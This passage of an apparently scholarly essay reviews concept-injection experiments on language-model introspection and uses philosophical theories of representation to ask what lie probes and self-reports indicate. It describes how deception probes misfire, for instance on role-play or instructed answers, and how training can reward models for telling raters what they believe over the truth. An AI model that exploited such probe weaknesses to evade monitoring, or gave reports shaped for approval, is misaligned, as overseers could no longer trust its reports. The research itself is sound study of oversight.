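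"Content-agnostic" detection still works better for some injected vectors than for others. Macar and colleagues injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B, and the detection rate ranged from 0% for "Monuments" to 97% for "Trees". Lindsey found that random vectors worked less well than concept vectors. Opus 4.1 detected only 9 in 100 random vectors, even when their size matched that of a concept vector at strength 8.

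Whether a model detects an injection therefore depends on which concept is injected, even if the model cannot name it. Suppose a researcher injects either "Trees" or "Monuments" into Gemma with equal probability. Anyone who knew those detection rates could infer from a bare "yes" that the concept was almost certainly "Trees", even though the model might still say "apple". The "yes" carries information about the concept for a receiver with the right background knowledge, which the model may lack.

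### What happens between the injection and the report

Macar and colleagues traced part of the process in Gemma by breaking the computation in its later layers into features, each of which responds to a particular pattern. Some features, which they call gates, make the model more likely to answer "no" and are most active when nobody has injected anything. An injection activates many weaker features in earlier layers, which suppress the gates and so allow the model to answer "yes".

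They tested this by intervening on the gates directly. When they injected a concept but returned the gates to their normal activity, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they injected no concept but copied in the gate activity from an injected run, the model falsely claimed a detection in up to 25.1% of trials. The model's answer therefore depended on the gates whether or not a concept had been injected.

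The gates also help address the worry that some concept vectors simply point towards "yes". If a single direction w decided the answer, adding v would change the score by w · v and adding −v would change it by −w · v, so at most one of them could push the model towards "yes". Macar and colleagues tested differences between pairs of concepts that the model detected well, and in 23.3% of pairs it detected both the difference and its exact opposite. A single direction that promotes "yes" cannot explain detection of both, although it explains some of the variation between concepts.

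In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models to report where an injection had occurred. Each prompt listed ten tokens, and the researchers injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with the token's label or "none". The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not infer the location from text it had already written, and no grader had to interpret the answer.

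| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

These are averages over six ways of labelling the tokens, and guessing among the ten positions would be correct 10% of the time. The choice of labels greatly affected the results. With digits in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13.3% of the trials without an injection.

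Zou and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible, which are the components that carry information from one token position to another. In each model, 32 heads in the middle layers affected whether the model reported any position, and one or two heads in a later layer affected which position it reported. Zou and colleagues call the first group gate heads and the second router heads. The gate heads are different components from Macar's gates.

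In one test, researchers set the gate heads' outputs to those from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs to those from an injection at another. Qwen named the router heads' position in 38.0% of trials and the gate heads' position in 2.9%, and the other two models gave similar results. This is good evidence that the reported position depends on the actual position through particular components. A general tendency to say yes could not produce this result, because the model has to choose among ten positions.

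Their test with random vectors is less decisive. Random vectors as large as the concept vectors produced no more position reports than no injection at all, and Zou and colleagues take this to mean that the mechanism responds to the injected content, not merely to a disturbance. But they had selected the 300 concepts that worked best from a large vocabulary and chosen the layer and strength to suit concept vectors, and they did not select random vectors in the same way. The result rules out a detector that responds to any large change, but not one that responds to many kinds of concept without distinguishing them.

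### Inside or outside

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a model might detect that something is odd without being able to tell whether the oddity is in its activations or in the text. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but included a prompt telling the model to be obsessed with a concept, using lines such as "You can't stop thinking about" followed by the word.

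Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B detected real injections with few false alarms on ordinary trials when the only options were an injected thought or no injected thought. But they also reported injected thoughts when Singh and colleagues had only changed the text. When the researchers added a third option for manipulated text, Llama performed near chance and tended to choose "injected thought", while Gemma mostly chose "no intervention". Qwen2.5 72B rarely reported anything, even with two options.

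A "yes" from these models depends on a disturbance, but it doesn't reliably indicate whether the disturbance was in the activations or in the prompt. Someone who can read the prompt could remove much of this ambiguity, so the receiver's knowledge again affects how informative the report is.

The injections were not very similar to Lindsey's, however. The best results for Llama came from layer 2, where the model has barely begun to process a word, so a change there may resemble a change of input. Singh and colleagues also searched later layers and reported the most accurate settings, so injecting at a different layer would probably not have improved these models' results. Claude might do better, but the researchers could not inject concepts into it.

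Lindsey injected a concept while Claude models read an unrelated sentence, then asked them to repeat the sentence and name the thought. All the models did substantially better than chance, so the injection did not simply make them misread the text. But the models had to name the concept, and the name is the part of a report most open to bypassing.

In their own task, Zou and colleagues replaced one of the ten words with a concept word or a random word and injected nothing. The models named the changed position in at most 11.1% of trials, about what guessing would give. But a new word in a list may not look odd, and an instruction to obsess about sushi is a much stronger disturbance.

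### Labels derived from activations

Singh and colleagues also re-examined a method from Ji-An and colleagues that does not inject anything. A probe sorts sentences into two groups by the model's activations along some direction. The model then sees labelled examples and has to label new sentences. It might succeed by monitoring its own activations, but if the direction distinguishes ethical from unethical acts, it could also succeed by judging the acts the sentences describe.

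To separate these explanations, Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before fitting the probe. This still produced a direction in the model's activations, but one that no longer matched an obvious property of the sentences. The accuracy of two Llama models fell close to that of always choosing the more common label. In another version of the task, a probe given only the words' initial vectors, before the model had processed any context, did about as well as the model.

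Singh and colleagues describe privileged access as a case where the text carries little information about a label and the activations carry a lot. With fixed weights, the text determines the activations, so this description can hold only for usable information, such as what an observer without the weights can extract.

An injection meets the condition in Shannon's sense, because the experimenter decides at random whether to inject and the text contains no trace of the decision. A model that detects injections better than chance must be using something besides the text. Singh and colleagues accept this but object that it isn't introspection in the strong sense, which they think requires a separate process directed at the model's other processing. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of such a process. For a user deciding whether to rely on a report, knowing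 which changes would alter the report matters more than knowing whether the process counts as introspection.

### The prompt and the training

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested 24 combinations of wording and background document. They measured accuracy as the average of the rate of "yes" answers after an injection and the rate of "no" answers without one, so 50% is chance. The table compares three models given the same accurate description of the experiment, with and without the document arguing that introspection is possible.

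| Model | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

The document helped both Qwen models and hurt Llama, which became less likely to say yes after an injection than without one. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did about as well with an inaccurate description, which said that the researcher had retrained its weights. It did best, at 84%, when the prompt asked vaguely whether some concept seemed salient and included meaningless filler text. A model could answer that question by drawing on the concept itself, without detecting that anyone had changed its activations.

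Post-training matters as much. In the version of Gemma with only pretraining, "yes" was about as common without an injection (42.3%) as with one. Macar and colleagues also tested the published training stages of OLMo 3.1 32B. The version trained on example dialogues still gave too many false alarms. The model could first tell trials with an injection from those without one after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training on any single subject area in the preference data produced some of this ability.

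The same training also seems to suppress reports. Gemma detected only 10.8% of injections at a strength of 2. After Macar and colleagues removed a direction associated with refusing requests, it detected 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. This resembles Šekrst's worry about trained denials of consciousness, but here the researchers know the right answer. Before this change, Gemma wrongly answered "no" on most injected trials, and the modified model's answers show that much of the information was available to it.

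### From injected states to ordinary ones

The studies used very different injections, so it is difficult to say which injection most resembles an ordinary state. The strengths in the table are on different scales and cannot be compared between rows.

| Study and main model | Layer and strength | What the report depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Claude Opus 4.1 | About two thirds through, 2 | A disturbance; the name may come directly from the vector |
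| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Layers 21–42 of 64, 20 | A disturbance, under some prompts; content was readable inside the model |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen3 235B | Clearest at layers 20–35, 5 to 6 | A disturbance, with little access to its content |
| Macar and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B | Layer 37 of 62, usually 4 | A disturbance, much more for some concepts than others |
| Singh and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B | Layer 2, 2 | A disturbance in either the text or the activations |
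| Zou and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B | First layer, 5 | The position of a concept selected for success |

In Zou's study, a strength of 5 means adding a vector five times as long as the activation already there. A model that notices a vector this large might still miss the smaller differences between its ordinary states. Lindsey cautions that injection puts models in an unnatural setting, and that it is unclear how the results translate to natural conditions.

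Macar and colleagues describe detection as recognizing whether an internal state is consistent with the rest of the context. An ordinary state usually is consistent, because the context produced it. If a role-play prompt leads a model to make a statement that it represents as false, that state may fit the context, so a mechanism that detects mismatches might not respond to it. A user who asks "Are you lying?" wants to know the content of the state rather than whether it fits the context. The injection experiments provide much better evidence about whether models can detect a disturbance than about whether they can report a state's content.

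Users don't ordinarily tell a model about injected thoughts either. Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" Injections raised the proportion of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

Some results are more encouraging. OLMo gained its ability to detect injections from preference training that was part of ordinary post-training, so the ability seems to be a by-product of something more general than practice at that task. In Gemma, some of the features that suppressed the gates relate to everyday subjects, such as geology when "Granite" was injected. They presumably respond to rocks in ordinary text as well, though that does not mean the model would report them.

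Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to normal use. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Claude normally called the word an accident, but if he had injected a "bread" vector into its activations before that point, it tended to accept the word as intended. The text was the same in both cases, so the answer depended partly on Claude's earlier activations. Developers and users sometimes write part of a model's reply, so this ability could be useful to a model. But the evidence for it still comes from an injection, and the effect was strongest at an earlier layer than in the main experiment. The two tasks probably rely on different processes, so success at one may be weak evidence of success at the other.

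Lederman and Mahowald limit their conclusions to injections and suggest that different mechanisms may dominate in other cases, such as reports about preferences. The experiments on trained traits support this caution. When models described their preferences accurately, they seemed to use the same weights for the descriptions as for the choices themselves, so they would not need to detect anything unusual.

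Ordinary states are difficult to study directly because they come from the text. If a prompt tells a model to think about aquariums and the model later says it was thinking about aquariums, it may just be repeating the prompt. An injection makes a clean test because the text gives no clue to it.

One compromise would be to copy activations between ordinary runs. A researcher could record a model's activations when it lies and when it answers honestly, copy each set into a separate neutral conversation, and ask the model whether it has been lying. Both copies would disturb the model, so a general detector of disturbances should respond to both. If the model answered yes only after receiving the activations from the lie, its answer would depend on what differed between the two sets. The researcher would still have to check that this difference was the lie itself, not the instruction that produced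 it or a direct increase in the probability of the word "yes".

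## What a probe or a report has the function of indicating

When a lie probe fires on an honest answer, its user will say that the probe was wrong, but the accounts of information do not explain why. On Dretske's 1981 definition, the false alarm carries no information that the model lied. A thermometer reading also carries no such information, and it is not wrong about lying, so a lack of information does not by itself make a reading wrong. Scarantino allows a false alarm to carry information, but only because it makes a lie more probable. The probe's alarm did make a lie more probable, so his account does not identify an error either. To call the reading wrong, the user needs a standard for what it should have indicated.

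### Mistakes and disjunctions

Philosophers ran into this problem when they tried to explain how a brain state can be about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* starts from a crude causal theory, on which a state represents that a cat is present if and only if cats are its only cause. Suppose a small fox makes Joan believe that there is a cat. Cats are not the only cause of this type of belief, so on the crude theory it can represent at most that there is a cat or a small fox, which makes Joan's belief true. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because each apparent error adds another item to a list joined by "or".

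Suppose a probe fires on 100 lies and on 20 honest answers that a model gave in character, and on nothing else. Its scores fit two descriptions. It may detect lies and have made 20 mistakes, or it may detect "a lie or an honest answer in character" and have made none.

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue for researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks, argues that the problem affects most of their methods. It imagines an image generator with an activation vector for horses that also becomes active when the picture shows a cow at night. The model may have mistaken the cow for a horse, but a researcher looking for a vector that is active if and only if there is a horse will pass over this one or conclude that it stands for several things. Correlations show only when the vector is active, so they can't establish whether its response to the cow was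 a mistake.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, also point out that correlation does not determine which of its causes a state represents. When someone sees a dog, the causes of the resulting brain state include the dog, the light it reflects and the image on the retina. An activation recorded during a lie likewise has several causes, including an instruction, perhaps an intention, and whatever the model has computed about the facts. Landau and Keren also cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and a target property grows with the size of the model. A larger model therefore gives researchers more chances to find a direction that matches a label by accident.

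### Three theories of function

In 1986 and 1988 Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. He kept the strict notion of indication, on which a state indicates that something is so only if it is so. But an object can have a function and fail to perform it. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, and a state can have the function of indicating cats even when a fox has caused it.

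Functions of this kind must not depend on anyone's intentions, or the theory would explain one mind by appealing to another. Most supporters therefore define a thing's function by its history, as the effect for which selection favoured things of its type. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped past animals survive, so only the pumping is a function. Dretske relied mainly on learning. For example, when an animal learns to act on an internal state because that state indicates food, the state acquires the function of indicating food.

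Millikan looks instead at what happens when something uses a sign. In one of her examples, a beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Diving helped past beavers only when there was danger, so the slap represents danger. Millikan calls the conditions that explain how the response helped "normal conditions", though they need not be common. Even if most slaps were false alarms, the slap would still represent danger as long as the occasional true alarm explained why beavers keep diving.

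The later layers of a language model would be the user, in Millikan's sense, of a direction in its activations. The direction would represent whatever had to be true for those layers to use it successfully in the way that led training to preserve it.

Nicholas Shea thinks success in use is not enough. In a 2007 paper he added an input condition, requiring the sign to carry information about what it represents. Without this condition, saying that the beavers escaped because the slap was true would mean little more than that they escaped because the conditions for escaping were met. Adding that danger was more likely given a slap explains more. A slap that raised the probability of danger from 1% to 20% would be wrong four times out of five but still well worth heeding. Harding's criteria for representation in language models combine the same ingredients: information, use and the possibility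 of misrepresentation.

### The frog

A frog snaps at small dark things that move across its field of view. In a pond these are usually flies, but in a laboratory the frog will also snap at lead pellets and swallow them. Some state in its visual system triggers the snap, and philosophers disagree about what that state represents.

| What the state represents | Edible fly | Lead pellet | Poisonous fly |
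|---|---|---|---|
| A small, dark, moving thing | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A fly | Correct | Error | Correct |
| Frog food | Correct | Error | Error |

Past frogs benefited from snapping at small dark things that were flies and were food. If these properties always occurred together in the pond, natural selection favoured responding to all three, and this history does not seem to determine which one the frog's response has the function of indicating. Fodor concluded that appealing to function does not solve the disjunction problem.

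Millikan replies that the frog's state represents food, because snapping helped the frog by putting food in its stomach, and the darkness of what it swallowed did not nourish it. Karen Neander, who also derives content from function, replies that the state represents small, dark, moving things, because the visual system contributed by responding to them. Both replies appeal to the same history but to different parts of it, and neither seems to rule the other out.

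Dretske thought that learning could narrow down what a state has the function of indicating. If an animal learns to recognise a predator by its outline, smell and call, and can learn further signs of it, no single sign accounts for the animal's internal state, so the predator itself is the best candidate. Developers do something similar when they train a probe on many styles of deception. But in Kumar's data every deceptive example also followed an instruction to deceive, so the instruction is also a candidate for what the probe has the function of indicating.

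In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) think worries about exact content are misguided if theories of content are treated as scientific explanations. A biologist can explain the frog's behaviour without choosing among the candidate contents. Someone monitoring a model has a more practical reason to choose, because she will use her probe on cases where a lie occurs without a role-play prompt, or the reverse, and the candidates give different verdicts on those cases.

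### Does history select the background?

The third premise of the argument for relativity is that nothing in a reading or a state selects one background. This leaves open whether an indicator's history might select one. If it always did, users would not have to choose a background, and the premise would matter much less.

For Millikan's magnetic bacteria, history comes close to determining which conditions are normal. A northern bacterium has its magnets because they helped its ancestors, which lived in northern waters. The normal conditions for its magnets therefore include those waters, but not the southern oceans or an arbitrary region drawn on a map.

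But history is better at determining the relevant place and time than at determining how to describe what a state has the function of indicating. It can establish that the relevant frogs lived in ponds without establishing whether their visual states had the function of indicating flies or dark specks.

Normal conditions determine what a state is supposed to indicate, which may be very different from what it indicates now. Suppose that in one laboratory nine out of ten things that make a frog snap are inedible pellets, and the rest are food. If the frog's visual state has the function of indicating food, it still has that function in the laboratory, and nine out of ten snaps are errors. But an observer who wants to know whether there is food in front of the frog needs the current probability, 10%, which she can get only from cases like the present one. Likewise, a safety team that knew a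 probe or a direction had the function of indicating falsehood would know what counts as a mistake, but would still need a reference class to work out how often the readings are mistaken on its own prompts.

Function also depends on which part of the history counts. Penguins' flippers evolved from wings that selection favoured for flying, but flying is not their function now. Some philosophers therefore hold that recent selection determines function. A language model goes through pretraining, then post-training, and sometimes further training by a customer. If pretraining produced a direction that helped predict text and post-training put it to another use, its function on this view would be the later one. If the model stopped using the direction after further training, it would be vestigial, like an emu's wing. A linear probe might still read it easily, although it no longer had a function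 in the model.

History can therefore provide a standard of error that does not depend on who is reading the probe. Information is still relative, however, because how much someone can learn about a state from a reading depends on the present conditions.

### Duplicates without a history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, creates an exact physical duplicate of a person. If functions come from history, nothing in this "Swampman" has a function, so none of his thoughts represents anything, even though he talks and behaves just like the original. Many people find this conclusion hard to believe.

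Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine two language models with identical weights. One acquired them through training, while the other was initialized with random weights that happened to match. They accept that the second model's states would represent nothing, because those states have no causal or selective history. This objection does not apply to an ordinary copy of a trained model, since developers make the copy because of what training did to the original.

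On Shea's less strict view, which Landau and Keren endorse, Swampman would have no settled content at first but would acquire it as he interacted with his surroundings and learned from success and failure. This view may apply less well to a language model, because its weights usually stay fixed during use. In an early version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggested that a model can acquire temporary functions from the examples in its prompt, but these would not last beyond the conversation.

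A probe fitted to the trained model would give the same scores on its accidental twin, because the two compute the same activations from every prompt, so it would catch the same lies and raise the same false alarms. On the historical theory, only the trained model represents its statements as false, yet a safety team would have no reason to treat the two differently. This suggests that the team needs a probe's readings to depend on whatever will affect the model's behaviour, even if the theory is right about what representation is.

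A reader of *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp* proposed a standard of error that doesn't depend on history. In the example, an observer sees a cow at night and her "horse" neuron becomes active. If she confidently expects to see a horse when someone shines a torch on the animal, she is mistaken. If she expects either brown fur or black and white patches, the neuron may correctly mean "horse or cow at night". Researchers could apply a similar test to a finished model by observing how its later layers use an activation. But this standard doesn't explain what makes the observer's expectation an expectation about horses. A language model's final prediction is only the next token, so by this standard alone, its errors may only be about text.

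### The probe and its maker

A probe's function has a simpler source, because someone built the probe for a purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a trackpad, whose function is to move the cursor because a designer intended it to. Such functions depend on a person's intentions, so they cannot explain how minds come to represent things. This is not a problem for a probe, because it is a weighted sum and nobody claims that it has a mind.

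If a developer builds a probe to detect deception, it is wrong by her standard whenever it fires on an honest answer. But the fitting procedure selected the probe's weights for separating two sets of labelled activations. Apollo's two sets differed only in the instruction, so the procedure favoured weights that distinguished the instructions. When such a probe flagged the Boeing spokesperson's truthful answer, it failed to do what its makers wanted, but it may have done what the fitting procedure selected it for, if the spokesperson role resembled the deceptive instruction.

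The probe raises the same problem as the frog, because deception and the instruction to deceive always went together in the training data the developer designed. Her intention to detect deception does not by itself improve the readings. But a probe, unlike a frog, has a maker who can change its history. She can add examples in which a model lies without an instruction or tells the truth despite one. She can also fit fifty probes, test them on such examples and keep the best, which adds another round of selection by a standard closer to her own.

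Distinguishing the two functions helps when reporting results. "The probe was wrong" usually means that it failed by its maker's standard, and different labels may fix this. If it also failed to separate new examples of the same two instructions, more data or a different layer might help.

### What training gives a model's own states

No one designs the individual directions inside a language model, so any functions they have must come from training. Training adjusts the weights many times, keeping changes that lower the prediction error or raise the reward. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this process resembles natural selection or learning closely enough to give some internal states the function of carrying information about the world.

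They require that the state carry information about something in the world, and that training favoured it because it carries that information. They think the first condition is easy to meet. People write text in response to the world, so a model trained on text has indirect causal links to what the text describes. Most people who think about enriched uranium have never been near any either, and depend on what others have written and said.

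For the second condition, they distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from ultimate functions it may serve by doing so. Their main argument concerns post-training, in which human raters rank a model's answers by criteria that include truthfulness, and developers train the model towards the answers that raters prefer. Whether an answer is truthful depends on the world, so training preserves states that help the model answer truthfully because they carry information about the world. If the model then states a falsehood, it has failed to perform one of its functions.

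In a 2026 summary of their argument for a philosophy blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière add an argument from pretraining that they describe as more tentative. It relies on Othello-GPT, a small model trained only to predict the next move in written records of Othello games. Nanda and colleagues found directions in its activations that recorded each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. A model that tracks the board predicts legal moves more accurately, so training would tend to favour these directions. If one of them recorded "mine" for a square that held the opponent's disc, it would misrepresent the board. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not expect this to generalise easily, because few subjects have rules as strict as a board game's.

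*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) accepts that selection history matters but disputes what was selected. It concludes that a pretrained model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs, as expressed in texts and raters' judgements. It holds that the states do not represent the world itself in either case, but adds that a model may not need to represent the world to understand things about it.

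Cojocariu (2026) raises a similar objection in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*. Teleosemantics gained its credibility as an account of animals, whose states were selected because they helped the animals feed and flee, whereas training selects language models for producing adequate language. On this view, a model's connection with the world derives from that of the people who rate it.

Suppose raters judge answers to 1,000 factual questions and are mistaken about 50 of them. A model that always gives the true answer satisfies the raters 950 times, while one that always gives the answer they believe satisfies them all 1,000 times. The frog's ancestors may never have met a lead pellet, but this training history does include cases where the raters' belief is false. The model is rewarded for matching their belief in those cases, which favours the ICML paper's side of the disagreement.

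This argument is not decisive, because selection can work only on the states a model actually develops. Predicting the raters' 50 mistakes might take much more machinery. If the model instead developed a state that tracks the truth, and training preserved it because it was right 950 times, then its function is to track the truth, even though it lost rewards in the other 50 cases. The rewards alone do not settle whether this happened, because it depends on the model's internal workings. Developers also train some models on problems that a program can check, such as whether a piece of code runs correctly, and in those cases the reward does not depend on a rater's belief.

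Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, raises the same issue about structure. A model's activations for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves, with similar colours close together. But the arrangement of colours may also resemble patterns in how people use colour words, and those patterns may explain the model's success. Williams holds that the resemblance to colours could ground content only if the model exploits it in a way that explains how the model performs some task. He takes seriously the possibility that text-only models do this.

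The outcome matters to someone who uses a truth probe, because if the direction it reads has the function of indicating what people believe, the probe could be working correctly when it marks an unpopular truth as false. Levinstein and Herrmann's worry about probes that detect "true and commonly believed" would then apply to the model's own states as well as to the probe.

This debate mostly leaves aside a difficulty about lies. A lie detector is meant to find a state that concerns the model's own statements, but much of the text in pretraining describes or quotes other liars. Keeping track of both the facts and the lie could help a model predict what a liar in a novel will say next. Training might then favour a state whose function is to indicate that whoever is speaking has said something false. If a probe read that state and fired when the model spoke as a conspiracy theorist, neither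 the probe nor the state would be in error, even if the model was not trying to deceive anyone.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that the contents of a model's states may be partly or wholly alien, because training rewards a model for things other than those that shaped human concepts. A direction might have a definite function that people have no word for. A label such as "deception" would then be only a rough translation, accurate in some contexts and misleading in others.

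### Reports rewarded for how they sound

Post-training can also give a self-report a function, but which function depends on what earns the reward. Suppose a model is in some state S in half of its conversations, and nothing in the text shows which ones. When people compare an answer that affirms S with one that denies it, they prefer the denial 80% of the time. The table gives the average reward for two ways of answering, first under these preferences and then if a researcher could measure S and score each answer against the measurement.

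| How the model answers | People judge the wording | A measurement of S is the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Always denies S | 80% | 50% |
| Affirms S only when it is in S | 50% | 100% |

When people judge reports by their wording, a report that varies with whether the model is in S receives less reward than a fixed denial, so training discourages any dependence on S that arises. Whether the model was in S never affected which answers people preferred. The denial therefore does not have the function of indicating that S is absent, though it may have the function of giving an answer that people approve of.

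This restates Šekrst's point about trained denials of consciousness. If a model in S says it is not in S, its sentence is false, because English words have their usual meanings whoever produces them. But the mechanism that produced the sentence has not malfunctioned, so developers could not fix the error by making the mechanism better at what training selected it for.

Raters can sometimes reward reports that depend on a state without seeing the state itself. If they know the right answer to a question, they can penalise confident mistakes and prefer "I am not certain" when the model would have been wrong. A state that makes errors more likely then affects the reward through those errors, and a report of uncertainty could acquire the function of indicating that state. When Binder and Plunkett trained models to describe themselves, their examples also had a measured standard, which was what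 the models had actually chosen or said.

### Reports trained on measured states

In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trains models to report states that researchers can read directly from the computation. Proprioception is the sense that lets people know where their limbs are without looking. Geiping separates it from introspection because an outside observer can check it. The equivalent for a language model is a report about an internal state. That state must exist whether or not the model reports it and must not appear in the model's text, and natural changes in the state must alter the report even when the text stays the same.

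The main example comes from mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. A typical question is which expert the router in layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat" earlier in the conversation. One of the models has 256 experts in each layer, so a random guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right. Other questions concern the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens, or the layer at which its prediction settled.

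The correct answers change during training because every weight update can change which expert the router picks. If Geiping had recorded the answers beforehand, many would soon have been out of date. Training would then have penalized the model for accurately reporting a state that had changed since the recording, and the model could have improved only by guessing the old answer from the text. Geiping therefore took each answer from the same forward pass used to compute the error.

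If layer 17 nearly always sends "cat" to the same expert, a model can memorise that fact instead of using its own routing to answer. To discourage this shortcut, Geiping kept a running table during training of the most common answer for each word and question, and gave examples a tenth of the usual weight when the table's answer was correct. The procedure had two stages, one with fixed answer templates and one in which the model answered freely in conversation.

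The models learned most of the tasks and lost little of their other abilities, but they could not learn to report what share of the routing weight the leading expert had received. What they learned carried over to longer conversations and to questions about tokens in the model's own earlier answers about routing. When training had changed the correct answer, the models mostly gave the current one, so they were not just repeating facts about an earlier version of themselves.

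These reports have a clearer function than almost any other self-report. Training rewarded them for naming the expert that the router had chosen in that same pass, so naming another expert is an error even if it is a sensible guess. This training history is compatible with far fewer competing descriptions of their function than the frog's evolutionary history is.

However, a clear function does not guarantee good performance. When the router ranks two experts almost equally, rounding differences can change which one it picks, depending on whether the computer processes one conversation at a time or several together. The text is the same in both cases, so these near-ties test whether the report follows the internal state. The models usually named one of the two experts, but were effectively guessing which one the router had picked.

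Geiping also forced changes in the routing. After the second stage of training, the models reported the altered choice more often than chance, except when a completely random expert replaced the top one. A model that worked out the likeliest experts from the text could do fairly well on milder changes but could not guess a random one. Geiping cautions that forcing the routing can disable whatever the model needs to answer. Still, given the results for near-ties and random replacements, the models may be calculating which expert the router should choose, in parallel with the router, without registering its actual choice. Geiping's definition deliberately allows any pathway from state to report, as long as the report changes with the state.

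Training a report this way requires a state that somebody can already measure. Anyone with access to the model can look up its routing, so the report is more a convenience than a source of new knowledge. Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed in 2023 that training models on questions with checkable answers might make them more reliable on questions whose answers can't be checked. Geiping found slight improvements on a test in which models answer questions about hypothetical sentences, which is weak support for this transfer.

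For lying, nobody has a measurement that could serve as the standard. A developer could instead use the score of a lie probe, and train the model to say that it is lying whenever the probe fires. But the report would then have the function of matching the probe. If the probe also fired during role-play, the model would learn to say it was lying whenever it played a part, and the agreement between its reports and the probe would not be independent evidence that either was right.
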